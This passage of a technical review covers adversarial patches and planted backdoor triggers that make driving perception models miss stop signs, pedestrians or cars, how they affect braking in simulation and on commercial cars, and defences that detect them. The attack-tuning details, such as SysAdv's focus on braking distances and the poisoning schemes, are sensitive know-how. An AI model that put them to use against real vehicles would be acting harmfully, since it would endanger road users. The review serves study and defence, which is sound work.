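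None of the attacks caused a violation. Averaged over the nine ranges, RP2 had made YOLOv2 miss the sign 71.2% of the time, SIB and FTE had each made YOLOv3 miss it about 53% of the time, FTE had made YOLOv5 miss it 41.0% of the time, and SIB had made Faster R-CNN miss it 5.2% of the time.

Braking distance, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, explains most of this result. Under hard braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. A car at 30 mph must therefore start braking at least 15 metres from the stop line. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLOv3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is less than one in a million, so even a tracker that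 retains undetected objects for only a few frames would keep the sign. The attack hid the sign beyond 25 metres, but the car did not yet need to brake there.

The average success rates also overstate the attacks' effect because they include misses that would have happened without an attack. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2's miss rate was 66.4% for the plain sign and 71.2% for the RP2 sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the RP2 sign slightly more often than the plain one. FTE had a larger effect on YOLOv5, which missed the FTE sign 41.0% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the plain sign.

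YOLOv2's poor range also weakens the finding of no violations. At 35 mph, a car has to brake about 20 metres away, where YOLOv2 detects no signs, so it should run a plain stop sign too. Wang and colleagues list no violations with plain signs at any speed, but they later leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, explaining that they include only settings where the car always stops for a plain sign. The result for RP2, the attack with the highest success rate, therefore probably comes from only the ten runs at 25 mph. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

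In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues found a similar gap between fooling the detector and changing what the car does. They studied the opposite error, in which a pattern on clothing makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. One pedestrian wearing the pattern biased the detector but never stopped the simulated car in ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of a larger pattern and walked alongside the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs. Two pedestrians standing still had no effect, probably because the car drove past them too quickly. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research into why some attacks on a model never affect the whole system.

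### SysAdv, an attack designed around braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to hide the sign where detecting it affects braking. Their method, SysAdv, keeps each attack's loss function but changes the sizes at which the sign appears during the search for a pattern.

Earlier attacks chose these sizes uniformly from a wide range. A car driving at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. If L is the sign's real size, D its distance and f the camera's focal length, its size in the image is s = Lf / D. For a car that starts at distance D₀, travels at speed v and records η frames per second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

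F = (D₀ − Lf / s) × η / v

The slope of F with respect to s is ηLf / (vs²), so the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s². A sign appears in four times as many frames at around 50 pixels wide as at around 100. SysAdv's first change, S1, samples sizes in these proportions.

The second change, S2, limits the range of sign sizes for which SysAdv optimises the pattern. It leaves out sizes seen from closer than the car's braking distance, where hiding the sign no longer affects whether the car can stop in time, and sizes seen from so far away that the detector would miss even a plain sign. The narrower range also makes the search easier. In a purely simulated test, an RP2 pattern made for signs of 30 to 100 pixels had an average success rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for one made for 30 to 416 pixels.

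The next table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, again with ten runs per setting.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original | S1 only | S2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

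Wang and colleagues summarise this as an increase of "around 70%", meaning percentage points, since the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Two other figures in the paper are relative increases. The rate at which detectors missed the sign rose by 33% overall (from an average of 55.2% to 73.5%) and by 122% within the distances that matter for braking (from 31.2% to 69.2%).

The attack was weakest at 25 mph, because a slower car can brake later and these patterns work badly at close range. With SysAdv, YOLOv5 missed the sign in 47.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, but in only 4.3% between 10 and 15 metres. The car always stopped in this setting until a further version with a smoother pattern raised the violation rate to 10%.

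### What the simulation leaves out

The simulator deletes detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to cluster in consecutive frames, so at the same average rate they would be more likely to last longer than the tracker keeps an undetected object. The simulation could therefore have missed some violations that the original attacks would cause, though not where the detector found the sign in nearly every frame.

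Gentler braking can also lead to more violations. At 3.4 m/s², which Wang and colleagues treat as a safe deceleration, a car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. At this deceleration, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, compared with none at 6 m/s². These violations may not all be due to the attack, because YOLOv5 found even a plain sign in only 25.3% of frames at 35 to 40 metres, and this test had no plain sign for comparison. SysAdv caused violations in at least 90% of runs with every combination of tracker and braking tested.

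All the attacks required full knowledge of the detector, and they were tested only in sunny weather. Nobody drove a real car toward the signs. The simulated system had no lidar to check the camera's detections, although lidar would help more with detecting a pedestrian than with reading a sign. Commercial systems may also keep a detected sign in memory for longer than the simulated system did.

Existing attacks can affect driving when the target is a pedestrian, contrary to the claim that they have no effect. Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt pattern published in 2020. They pasted it digitally into real video and fed the resulting detection rates into the simulator. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the SysAdv version in 82%.

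| Detector | 25 mph, original → SysAdv | 30 mph, original → SysAdv | 35 mph, original → SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| YOLOv3 | 0 → 50 | 50 → 100 | 80 → 100 |
| YOLOv5 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 80 | 60 → 90 |

Without a collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. The comparison between the two patterns is sounder because both were tested with the same detectors and at the same speeds.

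### Planted triggers have barely reached the simulator

No published closed-loop test from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a planted trigger to make a detector miss an object. The evidence that disappearance attacks cause violations or crashes therefore comes mainly from patch attacks.

The closest study is *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), which attacks a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of a driving video and passes its internal representation to a second network that plans the car's path. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. In the poisoned training clips, the rider appears in the first four frames but not in the next four, so the model learns to predict an empty road. Shuai and colleagues trained the planning network only on clean data.

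When 5% of the training clips were poisoned, the rider vanished from the predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, the rider vanished and the planned path did not give way, compared with 12.5% for a model trained on clean clips. A rider in blue caused both failures in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so the trigger was only partly specific.

Shuai and colleagues did not simulate the car carrying out its plan, so they report no collision rate. They also count a plan as unsafe if it continues forward beyond a small fixed threshold, which a car that brakes gently might also exceed. The model predicts images rather than bounding boxes, so the result only suggests how a backdoored detector might affect a planner. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) also plants backdoors in driving agents, but its triggers are manoeuvres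 by other cars and no object disappears.

Planted triggers could be more dangerous than patches at low speed, because some of them work very well at close range. The bear T-shirt hid its wearer from one-stage detectors in nearly all frames at up to 10 metres, whereas the stop-sign patterns were weakest at that range. But a tracker might already be tracking the pedestrian by then. Suppose the shirt starts to work at 10 metres and the car is driving at 25 mph. A tracker that keeps undetected objects for two seconds would keep the pedestrian for another 22 metres of driving, which is more than the distance left. One that keeps them for six frames at 30 frames per second would drop the pedestrian after about 2 metres, when the car should already be braking hard. A closed-loop test could measure whether the planner would then release the brakes.

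### A box that is present but wrong

An attack can also make driving less safe without making anything disappear. *ShrinkBox* plants a trigger that makes a detector draw a smaller box around a car, so that the car seems farther away. It targets cheap collision-warning systems that estimate distance from the size of the box. The attack uses the approximate relation

d = k / h + c

where d is the distance to the car, h is the height of its box, and k and c are constants fitted to the data. For each poisoned car, the attacker estimates d from h, adds 5 metres, and calculates the smaller height that matches the new distance. The width shrinks by the same proportion.

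On KITTI, a standard set of road images, the average distance error for cars with the trigger rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres for the most affected detector, a medium-sized YOLOv9. The success rate reached 96% when 4% of the eligible cars in the training data were poisoned. A prediction counts as a success if its box's height is closer to that of the shrunken box than to that of the true box. The rate covers only predictions that overlap the shrunken box with an IoU of at least 0.6, so it excludes cars that the detector missed or boxed very differently.

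*ShrinkBox* reports that mAP hardly changes, but it scores the triggered pictures against the shrunken boxes, so a high value partly measures the attack's success. Even by this measure, mAP stayed level only when the attacker poisoned at least 5% of the cars. The effect on recall against the true boxes depends on distance. If c is zero, the shrunken box for a car 20 metres away has 64% of the original area, so it counts as correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. At 10 metres it has 44%, so it counts as a miss. Recall can therefore stay high while the distance estimate gets worse, but mainly for cars more than about 12 metres away.

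Nobody has run ShrinkBox in a driving simulation. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of error in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* by adding 10 metres or more to OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car in front. They found OpenPilot highly vulnerable and stressed that automatic emergency braking should have its own sensors. If it uses the same corrupted distance, it also brakes late.

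Their emergency-braking rule gives a sense of how much a 5-metre error matters. The rule divides the distance to the car in front by the closing speed, and the car brakes when the result, in seconds, falls below its own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. A car at 50 mph approaching one at 30 mph would start braking at about 53 metres. With a 5-metre error, it would start at 48 metres, roughly half a second later. Braking at 6 m/s², it would close only 7 metres of that gap before slowing to the other car's speed, so the error would be harmless here. It could matter if the car in front braked suddenly, or if the system warned the driver only at the last moment.

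An error in an object's sideways position can do more damage. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a closed-loop test in which the attacker corrupted lidar data that cars share with each other, so that a stopped car partly blocking the lane appeared to be outside it. The attack delayed braking in four of ten cases. In the worst case, the approaching car was still moving at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds from a collision.

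### Weighting a miss by its consequences

Ordinary recall gives the same weight to a pedestrian in front of the car and one far behind it. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a measure that depends on how much a detection error changes the car's plan. They trained a neural network on human driving to predict where the car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. The network makes one prediction from the true objects and another from the detector's output. The measure, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two over all the future time steps:

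PKL = Σ D(P, Q), where D(P, Q) = Σ P × log(P / Q)

P is the probability of each position given the true objects, and Q is the same probability given the detected ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. For a simplified example with two outcomes, suppose the network gives a 90% chance of stopping when a pedestrian is present and 5% when the pedestrian is missing from its input. D is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If the missing pedestrian is behind the car and the chance of stopping is 5% either way, D is zero.

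On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes, PKL penalised a detector more for missing near or fast vehicles, while the official nuScenes score hardly changed. For scenes where the two measures disagreed, Philion and colleagues also asked people online which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the set that was worse according to PKL, though some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP.

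Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use a formula instead of a trained planner. They weight each object by its current distance from the car, the closest it will come if both keep their present velocities, and the time until then. Each of these three values x gives a score of 1 − x²/Z², or zero if x is greater than a chosen limit Z. The object's criticality combines the scores:

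criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-approach score) × (1 − time score)

Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects found divided by the total criticality of all the objects. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten pedestrians and misses two who are directly in the car's path, each with a criticality of 1. The car has already passed the eight it finds, who are 19 metres away. With a distance limit of 20 metres, each of them has a criticality of about 0.1. Ordinary recall is 0.8, but safety-weighted recall is about 0.28.

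When Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors with an average precision based on these weights, the order often differed from the usual one. It changed in 567 of 1,500 combinations of limits under the strictest matching rule, and in 1,425 under the loosest. Some of the changes came from tiny differences in score, as when the detector with the best ordinary score lost first place by 0.7895 to 0.7903. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) connects the two approaches and uses PKL to assess planned trajectories.

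These measures suit some attacks better than others. Philion and colleagues' planner receives road users, barriers and a few map layers, but no traffic signs, so PKL in this form would not change if a detector missed a stop sign. The criticality formula gives almost full weight to a car directly ahead that the vehicle is catching up with, whatever the distance, so the weight would barely change if ShrinkBox made that car appear 5 metres farther away. If the car ahead is keeping pace or pulling away, only its distance counts, and the same shift would lower its weight. The matching rule would reject the shifted detection, because nuScenes accepts a position error of at most 4 metres. Neither team tested its measure on a detector under attack. Anyone who did would need to report triggered scenes separately, since a rare trigger would hardly affect an average over a whole dataset.

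## Tests on commercial cars

The researchers who used stickers to make classifiers misread stop signs in 2017 wrote in an FAQ that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars", as Morris reported in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017). Almost all later studies of sign attacks also used academic detectors. The few that tried a production car each tested only one model, and some did not name it.

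Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the first large-scale test on commercial cars. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Wang also led the 2023 simulation study of stop-sign attacks.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that reads road signs through a camera and shows them on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on this function in four car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They did not have access to the detectors inside the cars, so they computed each pattern on a surrogate, a public detector used in place of the unknown one. The surrogates were YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They used the same three attacks as in the simulation study, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these were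 the only published hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on detectors the attacker could not inspect.

The team put the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and drove the cars past them at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly. The team tested each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate three times. With three attacks and two surrogates, 30 combinations would cover five of the eight possible pairings of car and sign, presumably because some of the cars read only one of the two signs.

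Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both worked against the stop-sign function of the same car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* gives the overall success rate as 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The 6.67% is a share of whole drives, while the original results for RP2 and SIB are shares of video frames, so they do not measure quite the same thing. Three runs are also too few to determine the rate for any one combination. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 63%, at which all three runs would fail about 5% of the time (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05), and three successes are compatible with a rate as low as about 37%. The 84 failed runs together are better evidence that these patterns rarely work on these cars.

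Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transferred patterns than academic detectors are. The evidence comes from one function of one car, but missing a stop sign in six drives out of six is a serious fault in a car on sale. They also conclude that success on one car doesn't generalise to others. The original FTE paper had reported fooling a commercial system, but the new tests found no such general effect.

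The university's press release (UC Irvine, 2025) was more alarming. It announced that stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and mentioned the number of rides given by Waymo's driverless taxis, which the study did not test. It gave little indication that 28 of the 30 combinations had failed.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden, which is one possible reason for the failures. They showed each car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory, and kept it there until they had passed its location. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. The system stores the sign's type and position until the car has finished reacting to it.

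The trackers in the 2023 simulation usually dropped an undetected object after five or six frames, a fraction of a second. A much longer memory is reasonable for a stop sign, which does not move. It would be less useful for a pedestrian, whose last known position soon becomes wrong, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that hide people.

When a car remembers the signs it detects, the usual success rate can be very misleading. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a car approaches a sign in two stages. The detector always finds the sign in the first stage and never finds it in the second. The hiding attack's average success rate is 50%, but the car has already stored the sign, so the attack doesn't change the system's output. An attack that created a false sign in only one of the two stages would also average 50%, but it would succeed completely because the car would store the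 false sign.

### Success over a whole approach

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a measure called SysHA (HA stands for "hiding attack"). Suppose a car drives a distance d towards a sign at speed v, with d divided into n equal segments. In segment i, the attack hides the sign from the detector with probability f_i. Let t be the minimum time the car must detect a sign to store it.

The car travels a distance of vt in that time. Over the whole approach it therefore has d/(vt) chances to store the sign, or k = d/(nvt) chances per segment. The attack has to succeed at every one of them. If the chances are independent, their probabilities multiply:

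SysHA = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k

With five segments and one chance in each, k is 1. An attack that works 90% of the time in every segment then has a SysHA of 0.9^5, or 59%. One that works 50% of the time has a SysHA of 0.5^5, or 3%.

The counterpart for attacks that create false signs is SysAA, where AA stands for "appearing attack". Here f_i is the probability that the detector reports the false sign. The attack fails only if it fails at every chance:

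SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k

The table compares the two measures for five segments with one chance in each.

| Success in each segment | Hiding a sign (SysHA) | Creating a false sign (SysAA) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

At 50% per segment, the gap is 93.8 percentage points, which matches Wang and colleagues' example of how large it can be. They also prove that hiding a sign is never easier than creating a false one if the success rates are equal. With at least one chance per segment, the reason is that SysHA is at most the lowest f_i and SysAA is at least the highest. SysHA is a product of probabilities, which cannot be greater than the smallest of them. Extra chances cannot lower SysAA, because the attack needs to succeed only once.

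In practice the rates are often unequal. Na and colleagues' patches hid snacks in 69.1% of frames but created false ones in only 24.0%. If a sign attack had those rates and the car had five independent chances, the ranking would reverse, with hiding succeeding 16% of the time and a false sign 75% of the time.

Many published success rates are much lower when measured by SysHA. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports that one rate, for attackers with full knowledge of the detector, falls from 56.8% to 6.6%. Two others fall from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These drops are about what we would expect if the detector had four to six independent chances to detect the sign and missed each time at the original average rate.

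The measure also affects which improvements to an attack seem worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that a design change could raise the usual success rate by more than 20% but the system-level rate by only about 1%. This is unsurprising given the formula. If the detector has five chances to spot the object, raising the attack's success rate from 30% to 50% in every segment increases SysHA by less than three points.

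### Whether memory explains the failures

With a success rate of 51.6% at each of five chances, the formula gives a SysHA of about 4%, close to the 6.67% in the road tests. This seems at first to explain the entire gap between the results in the original papers and those on commercial cars.

Memory can make a partly successful attack fail, but it does not fully explain the results for individual cars. The one car without memory should have been the easiest to fool, but no attack worked on it. The car that missed the stop sign does have memory, so the two successful patterns must have hidden the sign for almost the whole approach.

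None of the 30 combinations had both a success and a failure in its three drives. If a pattern had a 45% chance of success on each drive, three drives would include both about 74% of the time. On a given car, each pattern seems to have either suppressed the detector almost everywhere along the approach or reliably failed at some point.

Poor transfer is a more likely reason for many of the failures. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that tested the bear T-shirt) gives an example from attacks that create false signs. In digital tests, a false stop sign made with SIB to fool YOLOv3 succeeded 98.6% of the time on that detector, but only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on seven others. A car maker's own detector could easily differ from the surrogate at least as much as those seven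 differ from YOLOv3.

The scoring rule may also have contributed. A car without memory that detects a sign briefly would presumably also display it briefly, and a correct display counts as a failed attack. If so, a hiding attack needs an unbroken run of misses on any car, with or without memory.

Researchers could separate these explanations by parking each car at several distances from the altered sign and clearing its memory between positions. They could then measure how often the pattern fools the car's detector at each distance and check whether SysHA, calculated from those rates, predicts the outcome of a real drive. Wang and colleagues had to calculate SysHA from academic detectors, so they have not tested the formula directly on the commercial ones.

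### Independence, speed and missing attacks

Like the 2023 simulation, SysHA treats misses as independent, although real ones tend to cluster. In the extreme case, a pattern would either work or fail for the whole approach, and a success rate of 50% in every segment would give a system-level rate of 50% instead of 3%. Real approaches probably lie somewhere between independence and this extreme, so SysHA tends to underestimate hiding attacks, and the recalculated rates are best read as low estimates.

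The cars also drove slowly in the road tests, which gave them more chances to detect the sign. At lower speeds, k is therefore larger and SysHA is smaller. The next table assumes, for illustration, a 25-metre approach and a car that needs one second to store a sign.

| Speed | Chances to store the sign | SysHA at 50% per chance | SysHA at 90% per chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 11.2 | 0.04% | 31% |
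| 25 mph | 2.2 | 21% | 79% |
| 35 mph | 1.6 | 33% | 85% |

A pattern that fails in most drives at 5 mph could therefore succeed in most drives at 25 mph. The figures depend on t, which could be shorter than a second, because the memory test showed only that one second is long enough.

Speed also determines whether a late detection is useful. Under SysHA, an attack fails if the car stores the sign at any point before passing it. This rule is reasonable at 5 mph, because a car braking hard from that speed stops within half a metre. From 35 mph it needs about 20 metres, so a stop sign that first appears on the dashboard at 10 metres is detected too late. The road tests scored only what the car displayed and did not measure whether it would have braked.

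The three attacks were also fairly old by the time of the tests, as they first appeared between 2018 and 2022. The tests did not include SysAdv, which concentrates on the distances that matter for braking. A low success rate for RP2, SIB and FTE does not rule out a higher rate for newer patterns.

No test on a commercial car appears to have used a planted trigger to hide an object. Memory of detected signs would also make such an attack harder, unless the trigger worked almost every time. Dunnett and colleagues used real sticky notes to hide 59.59% of photographed signs from FCOS and 85.16% from DINO. If a detector had five independent chances to find a sign, and the trigger worked at those rates each time, SysHA would be about 8% for FCOS and 45% for DINO. A trigger that worked 99% of the time would give a SysHA of 95%, but it would have to be that reliable from the distance at which the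 detector first finds the sign.

### Later tests and recorded cases

The only known later test of a sign attack on production cars concerns false signs. Ma and colleagues developed DiffSign, which uses an image-generating model to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that detectors classify as road signs. They tried to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and another display a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car drove past the pattern ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. A passenger in the back seat watched the displays.

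The false signs appeared in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction that memory helps attacks that create signs, and Wang described such attacks in the UC Irvine release as "much easier than we expected". But the contrast with 6.67% for hiding attacks doesn't fairly measure how much memory matters, because the cars and signs were different and DiffSign's patterns transfer much better than the older ones. On eight academic detectors, DiffSign's patterns succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's false sign. A fairer comparison would use the same method to hide signs from the same two cars.

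Some physical tests use a moving car but do not test the car's own software. Cao and colleagues used a phone inside a car to film a person holding a printed patch as the car approached at about 7 km/h, then ran academic detectors on the video. Their patch hid the person from these detectors for longer than rival patches did, but the results do not show whether the car itself would have detected the person.

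As far as public sources show, car makers have not replied to the NDSS study. Wang and colleagues informed the companies and did not name the affected model. Their slides list five models, including one they did not test, so that readers cannot tell which four they used. Withholding the names protects drivers from anyone who might copy the attack, but it also keeps owners from learning whether their car has the fault or whether its maker has fixed it.

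There is no known record of anyone using a disappearance attack against a car's perception outside research. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an accident report might record only that the car failed to react.

The nearest case involves a roadside camera. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in an adversarial pattern and had it driven past a Flock number-plate camera at Def Con, a hacking conference. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the car but reportedly did not classify it as one. Carscoops' fuller account, *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), reports that the camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. The public demonstration provides no success rate.

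Ordinary misses would make a real attack hard to recognise. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the industry tests driving systems, practitioners report seeing clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians partly or entirely, for example because the clothes blended into the background. After a crash, investigators would need to recover the clothing or sign and test it on the same version of the detector to tell an attack from an ordinary miss.

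## Defences: noticing, removing and ruling out disappearance

A successful disappearance attack leaves no box for a defender to inspect, unlike a trigger that creates a false object or changes a label. A defence therefore needs other evidence, such as the candidate boxes that the detector normally discards, altered copies of the picture, or the detector's weights.

### Checking each picture at run time

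Chan and colleagues published a defence, Detector Cleanse, alongside their attacks. It takes each box that the detector returns, blends pieces of 100 other objects into it one at a time, and measures how evenly the detector then spreads its probability over the classes. The measure is entropy, where p is the probability of each class:

H = −Σ p × log p

Detector Cleanse flags a picture if the average entropy of any box differs from a normal value by more than a margin Δ. The defender estimates both from a few clean objects. Entropy is higher when the class probabilities are more even. With three classes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and three equal probabilities give 1.10. If a trigger creates a false person, "person" stays the most likely class whatever the defender blends in, so the average entropy is unusually low. A disappearance trigger weakens the true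 class, which makes the probabilities more even and the average entropy unusually high.

Chan and colleagues tested 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures on a backdoored Faster R-CNN. The table gives the results for disappearance.

| Margin Δ | Triggered pictures accepted | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.30 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.35 | 9.0% | 2.4% |

The published accuracy figures are inconsistent with these rates. With equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, the first row implies an accuracy of 91.8%, but Chan and colleagues give 83.5%, which is 100 minus the sum of the two rates. Their calculation would be correct if each rate were a share of all 1,000 pictures, but Detector Cleanse would then have accepted 12.6% to 18.0% of the triggered pictures.

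Even the lowest rejection rate, 2.4% of clean frames, would cause about 43 false alarms a minute in video at 30 frames per second.

Detector Cleanse also needs a box to test. In the attack experiments, the vanished boxes were still present with low scores, so a defender might find one by checking boxes far below the usual threshold. A trigger that suppressed every candidate more strongly could leave no box to test. Chan and colleagues attribute the accepted pictures to triggers that failed to lower the person's score, so some of those pictures were probably harmless.

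*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called TRACE that does not need a box for the hidden object. TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the image and records how confidently the detector finds it. It uses a stop sign because detectors recognise one almost anywhere, whereas they can miss a pasted surfboard after a slight shift. In a clean image, the detector's confidence in the stop sign stays high wherever it is pasted. Near a disappearance trigger, that confidence drops sharply, but it recovers when the stop sign covers the trigger completely, and the hidden object may then reappear too. TRACE measures how much these effects vary across the image, and high variance suggests a trigger.

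A second test, for false objects, blends in different backgrounds and checks for boxes whose scores stay suspiciously steady. TRACE combines the two results into one score. It needs only the detector's ordinary output, a set of background pictures and some reference pictures of objects.

The next table gives the AUROC for Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

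| Pictures and detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| COCO, DETR | 0.857 | 0.679 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.856 | 0.606 |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv5 | 0.905 | 0.652 |
| PASCAL VOC, DETR | 0.831 | 0.637 |

TRACE is clearly better than Detector Cleanse, which did much worse here than in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues object that Detector Cleanse assumes the defender knows the attacker's goal.

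An AUROC of 0.88 is still modest for a safety system. If the scores of clean and triggered pictures followed bell curves of equal width, a defender who accepted false alarms on 5% of clean pictures would catch only about half of the triggered ones. TRACE was weaker when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. A stop sign can hide a small patch more easily than it can hide a combination of two objects.

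Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the detector to behave consistently under both tests. They argue that TRACE withstands this because the attack becomes less successful as it becomes harder to notice. Their disappearance results support a less favourable reading, since many attackers would accept a lower success rate in exchange for being much harder to detect. With a light penalty for inconsistency, the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time and TRACE had an AUROC of 0.851. With a penalty ten times heavier, the attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time, but the AUROC fell to 0.576, barely better than guessing.

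The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted stop signs, which adds about 80 runs of the detector per picture. A detector that handles 30 pictures per second would need nearly three seconds to check each picture.

### Searching the detector for a trigger

A buyer can instead scan a detector before using it. The usual method, trigger inversion, resembles the search for an adversarial patch. The scanner takes a few clean pictures of each class and looks for a small pattern that makes the detector label objects of one class as another. If it finds a pattern that works unusually well, it reports a backdoor. To look for disappearance triggers, the scanner uses "background" as the new label.

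The missing box matters less here because the scanner works on all the candidates before the detector discards any. SSD, an early one-stage detector, produces 8,732 candidates per picture and returns about eight boxes on COCO. However, most candidates provide no useful information.

*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed why a simple search for a trigger fails. In one backdoored detector, about 85% of the candidates around an object already had a high background score without the trigger, and the trigger raised the score only for the other 15%. A simple search minimises the average of −log p over all these candidates, where p is the background probability. If 85 candidates have p = 0.999 and 15 have p = 0.5, the average loss is only about 0.10, so the search seems almost finished even though the detector still finds the object. In one of the paper's tests, the loss fell below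 0.1 while the success rate of the recovered pattern stayed at zero.

Django gives each candidate its own weight:

loss for one candidate = −IoU × G(p) × log p

IoU is the candidate's overlap with the real object. G is a bell curve that gives the most weight to candidates that are starting to change label, and little to those that have already changed. Its centre and width adjust during the search. This weighting is roughly the reverse of focal loss, which favours the hardest candidates.

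Searching for a trigger for every possible label change would also take far too long, because COCO's 80 classes allow 6,320 ordered pairs. Django first runs the detector on clean pictures and notes which wrong classes often appear among the top five predictions for each candidate, because a backdoor tends to shift these predictions even without the trigger. This leaves an average of about 93 pairs to search.

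Shen and colleagues tested 168 detectors, of which 34 had disappearance triggers, 34 had misclassification triggers and 100 were clean. They report an average AUROC of 0.913, where AUROC is the probability that a backdoored detector scores higher than a clean one. They pooled the two kinds of attack, so their method could be worse at identifying detectors with disappearance triggers than the average suggests.

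Largely the same group developed *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024). It identifies likely label changes by placing random patches on objects and seeing which other classes gain most. It then searches in two stages, first using every candidate near the object, then focusing on those whose scores have begun to change. It also restricts the pattern to a compact polygon, because some backdoors respond only to a trigger of almost exactly the right shape.

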